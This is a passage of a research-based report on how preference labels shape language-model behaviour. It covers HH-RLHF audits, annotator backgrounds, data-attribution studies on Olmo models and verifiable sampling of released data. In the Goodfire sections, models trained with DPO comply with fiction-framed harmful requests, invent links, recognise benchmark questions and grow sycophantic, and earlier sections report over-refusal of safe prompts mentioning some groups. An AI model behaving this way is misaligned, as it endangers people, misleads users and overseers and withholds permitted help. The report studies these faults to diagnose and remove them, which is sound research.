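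A reward model can learn from labels that are often wrong, as long as the errors are random. In the first example above, 68% of the labels still favour answer A, and with enough pairs a model can learn that A is better. This is the best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues, and an experiment supports it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a reward model that scored 0.843 on the benchmark RewardBench. The score fell only to 0.757 when half of the training labels were randomised, and to 0.532, close to guessing, when all of them were.

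*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) ran a similar test on HH-RLHF by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of the pairs. Swapping 10% reduced the reward model's accuracy by less than one point, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. But as more pairs were swapped, the gaps between scores shrank steadily and the model relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of the pairs swapped, which left no information in the labels. A developer who monitored only accuracy could miss much of this damage.

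The reply is less convincing for DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO and the related method SimPO deteriorated rapidly as the share of flipped labels rose. Real errors may not be random either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts and estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy, although nobody can check the estimate directly without repeated judgements. If annotators who are unsure tend to pick the longer answer, collecting more labels will reinforce that preference in the model.

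Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. Noisy labels in a released dataset are therefore no reason to assume that it had little effect on the model. A reward model's good benchmark score also doesn't show that the annotators held considered views.

### An audit of HH-RLHF

A reliable label can still mislead someone who takes "chosen" to mean "good". Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the conversations marked as chosen in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, about a tenth of them. The model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8%. In another 44.5%, the answer was harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had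 chosen them only because the alternative was worse. Some prompts posed no danger, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. Only one auditor read each conversation, so the study doesn't measure how far a second reader would have agreed.

The auditors then trained three small models that had not undergone extensive safety training. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it with DPO. One version used only the helpfulness data, another used all of HH-RLHF, and a third left out every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table gives the share of safe and unsafe test prompts that each version refused.

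| Model | Helpfulness only: safe / unsafe | All of HH-RLHF: safe / unsafe | Without identity terms: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset made the models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. Some of the answers counted as refusals were probably just confused. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a model might also use when apologising for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone.

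Refusals also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "Hispanic", but only 30% of those containing "young". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half of the dataset, while "young" and "old" are more common in the helpfulness half. A model could therefore learn to associate some groups with requests it should refuse, even if every annotator chose the less harmful answer.

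Removing the identity terms reduced refusals for almost every group. Refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, so part of the improvement may have come from having less safety data. The models were also small and old, and a modern chatbot trained on much more varied data might not learn the same association.

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing Bai and colleagues' work. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used HH-RLHF to test training methods or mentioned it as background. Half discussed a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable result of making models safer, although Bai and colleagues had raised it as a limitation of their data. By the time of the audit, developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models. Many of these developers only needed a public dataset to experiment on, so its wide use isn't evidence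 that they all agreed with its judgements about harm.

### What annotators' backgrounds make visible

The audit and the files cannot show whose idea of harm HH-RLHF records, because Anthropic did not link the labels to people. Two later datasets, PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment, do link labels to people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment and compared all three datasets. The figures below come from that comparison.

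| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Labels linked to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, and each rating links to a profile with details such as age, religion and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues used these profiles to rank 21 models separately for different groups. A small Mistral model rose seven places when they counted only participants in Africa, and a small Llama model fell seven places when they counted only those in Asia. Rankings from random samples of 100 people were also unstable, so chance may account for part of these shifts.

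Differences in topic complicate such comparisons because participants wrote their own prompts. Older people, for instance, asked about elections and travel more often than younger people did. A model could therefore do badly with a group because of what its members asked about. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing people who had held equal numbers of open-ended, values-related and controversial conversations.

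They also simulated asking only some people. They let panels of US participants pick a favourite model, then measured how much everyone else liked it. Panels of 100 men tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Panels of 100 white participants picked models that suited the US sample as a whole slightly better than the models representative panels picked, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model was US participants' top choice only 45% of the times they saw it, usually beside three others.

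Each PRISM prompt had only one annotator, so the dataset can't be used to compare two people's judgements of the same pair of responses. Community Alignment allows that comparison for the prompts that at least ten people judged.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, people's average choices spread widely around a single peak near the balanced answers. This pattern does not look like general indifference or a split into two opposed camps. Because the spread is wide, a country's average is a poor guide to what any one person there wants.

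Annotators can show these differences only if the answers contain them. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. With Community Alignment's instruction to reflect diverse values, 60% did.

Even a large dataset can leave few comparisons in each part when an analyst divides it by both group and subject. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated their sycophancy analysis of Community Alignment using only US annotators. When the user had made a false factual claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 10.1 points. The 375 comparisons behind this figure come from only about 125 choices, because each choice among four answers produces three comparisons. The margin of error could therefore be as large as 12 points, so these annotators may have favoured agreement with false claims or had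 no preference.

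## Predicting behaviour from the labels and tracing it back to them

Some researchers use preference labels to predict how training will change a model. Others start with something a trained model does and look for the examples responsible, which is called training data attribution. In both cases, the best test is to change the data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Few developers publish enough for outsiders to do this, so most of the evidence comes from the Allen Institute's Olmo models.

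### Olmo 3's preference data

Dolci is the Allen Institute's name for all of Olmo 3's post-training data. The preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for everyday conversation, contains about 260,000 pairs. The labels come from AI feedback and from rules about which model's answer should win, as *Olmo 3* describes.

| Pairs | Where the answers came from | Why the chosen answer won |
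|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | It came from the larger model |
| 125,000 | A pool of models that always included some weak ones | GPT-4.1 rated it above the other answer |
| 10,000, all conversations with several turns | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, or the two Qwen models | It came from the stronger model |

In just over half of the pairs, neither a person nor a model compared the answers. If Qwen3 32B complied with a dangerous request and Qwen3 0.6B refused it, the compliant answer became the preferred one, regardless of what anyone at the Allen Institute would have wanted. About a tenth of the prompts came from safety datasets, so these cases matter.

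Results from Dolci may not carry over to human labels. A rule that always prefers one model's answers produces labels that reflect every consistent difference between the two models, including differences nobody noticed. Human annotators react to particular answers, disagree with one another and make errors, so the patterns in their labels could be weaker or harder to find.

The Allen Institute could not easily predict Dolci's effects either. When it added more coding prompts to the preference data, scores on coding benchmarks fell, so a count of prompts by subject is a poor guide to what a model will learn. Scores on two other benchmarks rose until the model had trained on 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or declined, while scores on a mathematics benchmark kept rising for longer. The Institute built nine candidate mixtures and chose one by testing them.

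### Predicting what DPO will strengthen

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for looking inside models, tried to predict the effects of DPO on Dolci before running it. Its paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features, as Movva and colleagues did. They applied theirs to an outside model's embeddings, while Goodfire applied its own to the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) of the model it was about to train. The features therefore represent distinctions that model already makes.

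The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data. They then took these steps:

1. They ran the autoencoder over both answers in every pair and grouped features that tended to appear together. Each group roughly corresponds to a concept, such as refusing a request or discussing scripture.
2. They sorted the pairs into clusters by the concepts that appeared in either answer, ignoring which answer had won.
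3. For each pair, they gave a feature the value 1 if it appeared only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appeared only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. They averaged these values over all the features in a concept.
4. They took the concept's average inside a cluster and subtracted its average in the rest of the data.
5. They repeated the calculation on two halves of the data and kept only results with the same sign in both.

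Suppose the concept of refusing averages −0.30 in a cluster of crime stories and −0.05 in all other pairs. The difference of −0.25 suggests that DPO will make the model less willing to refuse requests for such stories. The subtraction removes tendencies found across the whole dataset. For example, chosen answers are often longer, and a longer answer is likely to contain more of almost any concept.

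Goodfire also ran a version that first groups prompts with similar content, then measures which concepts the labels favour more strongly for each group than for other prompts. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained the model with DPO. They compared its answers to Dolci prompts before and after training, and measured how much more or less common each concept had become. The predictions based on answers matched the observed changes with an R² of 0.9, and those based on prompts with an R² of 0.58.

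R² is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with another set accounts for. A value of 0.9 here means that the concepts Goodfire expected to increase most generally did increase most. It does not mean that Goodfire could predict 90% of the model's behaviours or answers. The test prompts came from the training data, so the figure does not show how well the predictions hold for other kinds of request.

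The researchers expected the prompt-based predictions to do worse because a cluster of similar prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. Those roughly 260 pairs may be too few to change the model noticeably.

Both versions compare the chosen answer with the rejected one and ignore what the model itself would have written. This could matter for human labels such as those in HH-RLHF, where auditors found that many of the chosen answers were harmful. If a model already refuses dangerous requests, training it to prefer the less harmful of two harmful answers could make it less safe, even though the safer answer is labelled as preferred in every pair.

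### Faults that appeared after DPO

The clearest fault was that the model stopped refusing some harmful requests after DPO. Many of the preference pairs responsible for this used a fictional setting to make a harmful request look acceptable. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a less technical account of the same research, quotes a prompt set in a world called Cyberia, where a rogue AI has to find a dealer who will discreetly supply a certain substance. The chosen answer complies, while the rejected one refuses. The trained model behaved similarly when asked to describe, for a thriller, how a character had illegally made a handgun fully automatic. It had refused this request before DPO but tried to help afterwards.

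Goodfire confirmed the change on standard safety benchmarks, using Llama and Olmo models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the largest, it used Tülu 3's preference data instead of Dolci. All the models complied with more harmful requests after DPO. They also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, so part of the change was an improvement.

A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the average safety score of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B on the Allen Institute's own tests rose slightly, from 89.5 after SFT to 89.9 after DPO. The 32-billion-parameter version's score, however, fell from 92.1 to 88.9.

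The prompt-based predictions revealed narrower faults. After DPO, the model gave many more links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, but nearly all the web addresses were invented, so its answers looked more helpful than they were. It also became better at naming the benchmark that a test question came from, which makes its scores on those benchmarks less trustworthy.

Another fault was praising users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire had expected DPO to increase sycophancy generally, but its broad tests showed little change, though an average over many subjects can hide a change confined to one.

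The strangest cluster consisted of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen answers described this in detail, while the rejected answers politely declined. After DPO, the model readily wrote such stories. A developer would probably not think to test for this in advance, and the method may be most useful for finding such faults.

### Whether Goodfire could remove them

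A correlation between the data and the model's behaviour does not prove that particular pairs caused the change. Goodfire therefore planted some behaviours in the training data. In one experiment, it rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts to mention goblins. It also created preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, in which the chosen answer mentioned goblins and the rejected answer did not. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. Goodfire also planted cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict in the same way.

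It then tried four ways of stopping the model from learning a trait during DPO.

| Method | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Token filtering | They left words that expressed the trait out of the training signal |
| Reward shaping | They subtracted points from an answer's reward in proportion to how strongly it showed the trait |
| Inoculation prompting | They added an instruction asking for the trait during training, then removed it afterwards |
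| Activation steering | They pushed the model's activations towards the trait during training, so that it had less need to learn it |

Inoculation prompting works because a model that has been told to mention goblins does not have to change its usual behaviour to match the chosen answer. All four methods could substantially reduce the planted traits, though token filtering was less effective on diffuse traits such as formality.

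This was an easier problem than finding an unknown fault. Five per cent of Dolci's preference data is roughly 13,000 pairs, about 50 times the size of a typical prompt cluster. Goodfire also built its detectors for the removal tests from examples of traits it had chosen, so it already knew what to look for.

The results for the real faults were mixed. Reward shaping restored refusals of harmful requests while preserving much of the improvement on other benchmarks. That is useful to a developer, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers could strengthen the correction until the model refused more than it would have without the suspect pairs. A correction that strong might restore refusals regardless of what had weakened them.

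Goodfire also tried to remove four of the narrower faults: the invented links, the physics sycophancy, the strange fan fiction and the recognition of benchmarks. The best correction reduced each of them on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and the links were still more common than before DPO.

The fan fiction shows one reason for this. Goodfire searched the preference pairs for telltale patterns and removed the matches, yet DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write the stories. The SFT data also contained a larger cluster of these stories. Someone with only the preference pairs would have found a plausible cause and missed what may have been a more important one.

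### Tracing one fault to its pairs

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* looks for the preference pairs that caused a known fault in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Allen Institute model. The model's DPO data consisted of 378,000 pairs written by 20 language models. After DPO, it complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when they came with an instruction about style or format. For example, it would write a message spreading false information about a competitor if the user asked for no more than 50 words, but refused without the word limit.

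The researchers collected 150 requests of this kind. For each one, they took the refusal from before DPO and the harmful answer from after it. They ran both through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations for each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. They then averaged the 150 differences to get a list of numbers representing the change in behaviour, which they call a probe.

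They did the same for every training pair, subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's. They then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Training on a high-scoring pair should push the model towards the harmful behaviour.

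A high rank does not prove that a pair caused anything, because some pair will always rank first. The researchers therefore edited the data and repeated the DPO training.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% |
| Removed data from the four most problematic of the 20 source models | 84% |

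These are relative reductions. If the model had originally given harmful answers to 30 requests in 100, a 63% reduction would leave about 11. Filtering provides the best evidence of cause in the table, because it removes pairs without teaching the model anything new. Swapping the labels also trains the model to refuse, which probably explains some of the extra reduction. Filtering did not hurt performance in mathematics or instruction following, while swapping slightly lowered the mathematics score.

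Goodfire compared the probe with two other attribution methods. One asked GPT-5-mini to rate how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The other used gradients, which measure how training on an example would change the model's parameters. The probe worked best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed the smallest number they tried. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

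The top-ranked pairs included crude stories about real or fictional people and a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In each, the chosen answer complied and the rejected answer refused. Goodfire suggests that many such pairs have the wrong label. Whether they do depends on what the developer wanted, since some would be happy for a model to write a mocking poem. Pairs with the opposite pattern ranked at the bottom, including one in which the chosen answer refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The dataset therefore rewarded refusing some requests and complying with fairly similar ones, and nobody could have told from a few examples which behaviour would prevail.

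### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after its DPO stage. The rate at which it abandoned a correct answer to a factual question when the user objected rose from 12% to 32%. The researchers ranked Dolci's pairs with the same Goodfire probe method and removed up to 60,000 of them, but this had little effect on the increase.

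The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% contained more than one turn of conversation, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The model did not give up a correct answer under pressure in any of those. The researchers also used a model to find answers that endorsed a false premise in the user's prompt. When only one answer in a pair did so, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. An analyst who counted how often such answers were chosen would have concluded that Dolci discourages agreement with mistaken users, and would have predicted the wrong change in behaviour.

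The names of the models that wrote the answers were much more informative. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers in the large-against-small half of Dolci, gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. The researchers regenerated the answers with other combinations of models and trained 15 new versions of Olmo. They compared each version's sycophancy with this quantity:

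ln(sycophancy rate of the chosen model / sycophancy rate of the rejected model)

The R² was 0.76. Training on the original large-against-small answers with the labels reversed reduced the model's sycophancy rate to 0.6%, well below its level before DPO.

DPO makes the trained model more like the model that wrote the chosen answers and less like the one that wrote the rejected answers, apparently even in ways that no single pair reveals. Every pair carries a little of the difference between those two models. Training on about 75,000 randomly selected pairs from the large-against-small half of Dolci reproduced the full effect, so a developer could delete most of the dataset and still have the problem.

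This makes the missing model names in a dataset such as HelpSteer3-Preference a more serious omission for someone studying a release, and it makes it less reassuring to read the pairs and find nothing wrong. The effect may well be weaker when many models supply both the chosen and the rejected answers. That would help to explain why the half of Dolci judged by GPT-4.1, which drew on a varied pool of models, produced less sycophancy.

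### When removing examples makes no difference

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported that filtering had failed for most of the behaviours they studied. They studied SFT rather than DPO, so each example was a single answer for the model to imitate, with no preference label. Their results are relevant to preference data mainly because they show how a behaviour can seem to come from a dataset when it arose earlier.

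They started from Olmo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and SFT. To save computing power, they used about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning model, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They then chose seven behaviours that were more common after this training:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
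- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They used four attribution methods to score each training example for its likely contribution to each behaviour. A language model rated the examples. A probe checked for activations typical of the behaviour. A third method compared how training had shifted the model's activations on each example with how it had shifted them on questions that brought out the behaviour. The fourth, EK-FAC, used gradients to estimate how the model would change if an example were removed from the training data.

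Rosser and Lee removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, and later 25%, and retrained the model. For nearly every behaviour, this worked no better than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Deleting all bold markers from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

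Refusal was the exception, because filtering with the probe or the language model did reduce it. Further tests supported a causal link. A model that Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems showed most of the other behaviours to some degree but did not refuse more than before. Refusals appeared when they added the examples that their methods had linked to refusal.

### Why only refusal responded

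Rosser and Lee's main explanation is that Olmo 3 had already learned most of these behaviours before SFT. Its mid-training used 100 billion tokens, including instructions, worked reasoning and data from Tülu 3. The model may have learned from these how a typical AI assistant behaves, including its formatting, even-handedness and sympathetic tone. SFT then only had to make it act as an assistant more consistently, and coding problems could do that just as well as examples about feelings.

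One test supports this. Rosser and Lee made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in its training data. For several behaviours, adding that word and excluding unusable answers closed the whole gap between the mid-trained model and the model after SFT. Adding the word did not increase refusals at all, which suggests that the model learned to refuse during SFT. If so, the examples that taught it to refuse were still in the dataset, and the researchers could remove them.

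The explanation does not fit every case. The model also seemed to learn partly during SFT to tell users that their feelings are valid, but filtering did not remove this behaviour. Rosser and Lee accept that the cause may instead be spread thinly across the whole dataset, as it was for Olmo 3's sycophancy. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before mid-training, but still less well than they had expected.

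Their small model was also an imperfect substitute for Olmo 3. It gave usable answers to 49% of the test questions, compared with 98% for the released model. In one case filtering appeared to succeed, reducing references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model seemed to have barely learned to act as an assistant.

The attribution methods were probably not useless. Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Each method selected 6,000 of the 12,000 examples for removal.

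| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model | 97% | 0.0% |

The methods therefore worked when a distinct group of examples caused the behaviour. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky examples than the activation method but reduced the harm much less, so a method can find more of the bad examples and still miss more of the influential ones.

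Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) examined that difference more closely in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They trained Olmo 3 7B by SFT on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

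The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores calculated with one model helped to filter data for another, but not as well as scores from the model the researchers were training. An analyst who traces a behaviour using a substitute model could therefore pick out the wrong examples.

### Which stage sets a model's values

A released set of preference labels can explain a model's values only to the extent that preference training formed them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how models' positions changed during post-training. At many checkpoints, they asked small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic.

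Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had a large, early effect that depended on the dataset. Training a Llama model on WildChat conversations raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points.

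Preference training on UltraFeedback usually changed the model's answers less. DPO lowered neutral answers about immigration by 12 points and raised supportive answers about climate change by only 1. On the same preference data, supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from preference training as minimal, which does not seem to fit every algorithm they tried.

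Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small effects of preference training to the data. In standard preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers tend to take similar positions, so training on the labels does little to change the model's position. When the researchers built a synthetic dataset in which the two answers expressed clearly different values, preference training did shift the models. Analysts can check a release for the same pattern. If both answers to questions about immigration usually take the same position, the labels probably did not determine the model's position on immigration.

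The Olmo studies also trace different behaviours to different stages of training. SFT taught Olmo 3 to refuse more, and DPO partly reversed this. Its tendency to give in to objections grew mainly during DPO, while its even-handed tone may go back to mid-training. A reader with only the preference pairs would have a reasonable chance of explaining why refusals fell during DPO, but almost no chance of explaining the tone.

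### What the researchers needed besides labels

All of these groups used more than preference labels. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) lists what Goodfire used in its work on Dolci: the individual pairs, checkpoints from between training stages, the training recipes and a standard set of evaluations. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, said that because the whole process was reproducible, "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect.

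The checkpoints matter most for attribution. Goodfire's probe represents the difference between a model's answers before and after DPO, so building it requires both versions of the model. A finished model that complies with a harmful request may have learned to do so during DPO, or may never have learned to refuse. Rosser and Lee needed an even earlier checkpoint, and knowledge of the mid-training data, to suggest why their filtering had failed.

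Training recipes let researchers repeat a stage with only one thing changed. Without the original settings, they could not tell whether a difference in the model came from removing preference pairs or from, say, a higher learning rate. Evaluations show whether a correction damaged something else. For example, a model may stop giving harmful answers because it has lost its ability to answer questions.

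Retraining is expensive even with small models. Rosser and Lee spent more time and money on it than on attribution, so they tested removal in small steps for only one behaviour and one method. An outsider who has the labels but not the original model can train a different model on them, as Goodfire did with Llama 3.1 8B. This shows what a model can learn from the labels, but different examples may have mattered most to the original model.

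## Judging what the unreleased part could change

An outsider with only some of a model's preference labels can't repeat the tracing experiments that researchers ran on Olmo 3. They may still be able to infer limits on what the missing labels contain, depending on how the developer chose which labels to release.

### What a random sample rules out

Suppose a developer trained a model on 1,000,000 preference pairs and released a random 10,000 of them. The release would give good estimates of how often common patterns occur in the full set. If the longer answer wins in 58% of the released pairs, the margin of error for the full set is about 1 point.

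It is a much poorer guide to rare kinds of pair. Suppose 100 of the million pairs concern users who want to stop taking their medication. Each pair has a 99% chance of staying unreleased, so the probability that all of them do is:

0.99^100 = 0.37

| Pairs of one kind in the full set | Expected number in the release | Chance that the release has none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
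| 300 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

If the full set contained 50 unrelated clusters of 100 pairs each, about 18 of them would be missing from the release entirely.

More usually, a reader finds no examples of some kind of pair and needs to work out how common it could still be. If that kind makes up a share s of the full set, the chance that 10,000 random pairs include none is about (1 − s)^10,000. This falls to 5% when s is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The reader can therefore say with 95% confidence that the missing kind makes up no more than about 0.03% of the full set, which still allows 300 pairs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) uses the same calculation to remind surgeons that a complication they have not seen in n operations could still have a risk as high as 3/n.

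The limit on the share depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the full set. With a sample of 10,000 pairs from a set of 10 million, the limit would still be 0.03%, but that would mean up to 3,000 pairs in the full set.

A few hundred unreleased pairs may be enough to change a model's behaviour, since findings from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a small or harmless-looking part of the training data can do so. Goodfire linked several narrow faults to clusters that often made up only about 0.1% of Dolci's pairs, and Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on pairs that looked harmless.

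A random 1% sample of Dolci, about 2,600 pairs, would have a 93% chance of including at least one pair from a cluster of that size (about 260 pairs), but only a 12% chance of including five or more. An analyst who found two odd stories in the sample might not recognise them as part of a pattern.

The 0.03% limit also assumes that the reader would recognise every example they saw. A reader who noticed only half would have to double the limit to 0.06%, or 600 pairs. If no single pair reveals the problem, as with Olmo 3's sycophancy, finding nothing sets no limit. *Don't look now* (2026), a paper on funding for replacing lead water pipes in the US, describes a similar case. Inspectors who look at the outside of a pipe cannot detect a lead lining on the inside, so even inspecting pipes at random would find none.

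The limit also depends on how the developer drew the sample. If the 10,000 released pairs came from about 278 rankings of nine answers, like those in InstructGPT, the sample would contain only about 278 independent draws, and the limit would be 3/278, or about 1% of prompts.

### When the developer chooses the sample

None of these limits holds if the developer chose which pairs to release. Suppose that in 50,000 of the million pairs, the chosen answer flatters the user. A random release of 10,000 would contain about 500 of them, but a developer could pick 10,000 pairs that include none. A reader who mistook this for a random sample would conclude that at most 300 of the million pairs favor flattery, when the true number is 50,000. Without knowing how the developer chose, the reader can conclude only that the number is between 0 and 990,000.

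The developer may have left out pairs without meaning to mislead anyone, perhaps because of a vendor's contract or because the conversations contained personal information. Removing conversations with personal information would exclude many requests for advice about health and relationships, where flattery can do a lot of harm.

A non-random sample can still show that the full set contains something. If a release contains 40 pairs in which the chosen answer endorses a user's false belief, the full set contains at least 40 such pairs. But readers can't estimate the total from those 40, or assume that a subject missing from the release is rare in the full set.

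A developer can restore the limits by stating a random sampling rule, but only if someone can check that it followed the rule. The US drinking water regulations, for example, do not ensure this. They require water systems to check a random subset of the pipes recorded as not containing lead, and allow "a random number generator or lottery method", but they do not require the system to publish a seed, the starting number that would let someone else repeat the draw. *Don't look now* points out that nobody outside the water system can check the draw. If inspectors cannot get access to a pipe, the system picks another at random, which gives it a way to avoid addresses it does not want inspected. A developer that replaced every pair it was unable to publish could likewise avoid pairs it did not want to release.

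### Making the draw checkable

A published seed is not enough if the developer picked the seed, because it could try several and keep the one that gave the most flattering sample. It could also alter the data after learning which pairs it had to publish. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a procedure that prevents both. They designed it mainly for private test questions, but it would work in the same way for preference pairs:

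1. The developer computes a hash of each pair, a short code that would be different if anyone changed the pair. It mixes in a secret random value so that nobody can work out the text from the code.
2. It signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers, which record when the list arrived.
3. A public randomness beacon, a network that produces a new random number every three seconds, then produces a number that nobody could have predicted when the developer signed the list. This number determines which pairs the developer must publish.
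4. Anyone can repeat the selection and check the published pairs against their hashes. If the developer withholds a selected pair, the audit fails.

The draw is fair if at least one of the required servers is honest and the beacon's colluding operators are too few to control it. Computing time is not much of an obstacle, since a laptop can prepare a list of 100,000 items in about 0.2 seconds.

The developer could still cheat by registering several lists of the same data, perhaps in a different order each time, and showing only the most favorable result. With five secret draws from the million pairs, it would have a 90% chance of avoiding a cluster of 100 pairs, up from 37% with one. Extra draws help the developer much less when the problem is widespread. Karamuk and colleagues give an example in which a developer has 1,000 items, 50 of them bad, and must reveal 100. Five draws raise its chance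 of hiding all the bad ones from 0.45% to only 2.2%.

The proposed remedy is for the auditor and developer to agree on a name for the audit in advance. Each server accepts only one list under that name, and the auditor queries the servers directly to check which list they hold. This stops the developer from abandoning an unfavourable draw and blaming a technical fault, though a real fault would also make the audit fail.

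A fair draw from the list does not prove that the list is complete. The developer could register a million pairs and train on two million, or give a small group of pairs extra weight in training. To rule out either, an outsider would need evidence about the training run.

Researchers have begun to build tools for checking whether a model was trained only on the data its developer declared. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes that a developer commit to its training set in advance, draw each batch using a seed that others can check, and supply a mathematical proof that each update used the batch correctly. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It records a fingerprint of the model and its data at every update, then replays a random selection of the updates to check them. This slowed the training of a model with 2 billion parameters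 by at most 19%. The developer can keep undeclared data private, but an outsider would learn that some was used.

The fast version of Liu and Sharma's system relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's machines, and it is secure only if the developer cannot tamper with that program. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than the leading commercial models.

### Why complete labels do not determine the scores

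Even if a developer released all million pairs and proved that the set was complete, the labels would not determine the reward model's scores. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score gaps, a developer could add any constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next, without changing a single prediction:

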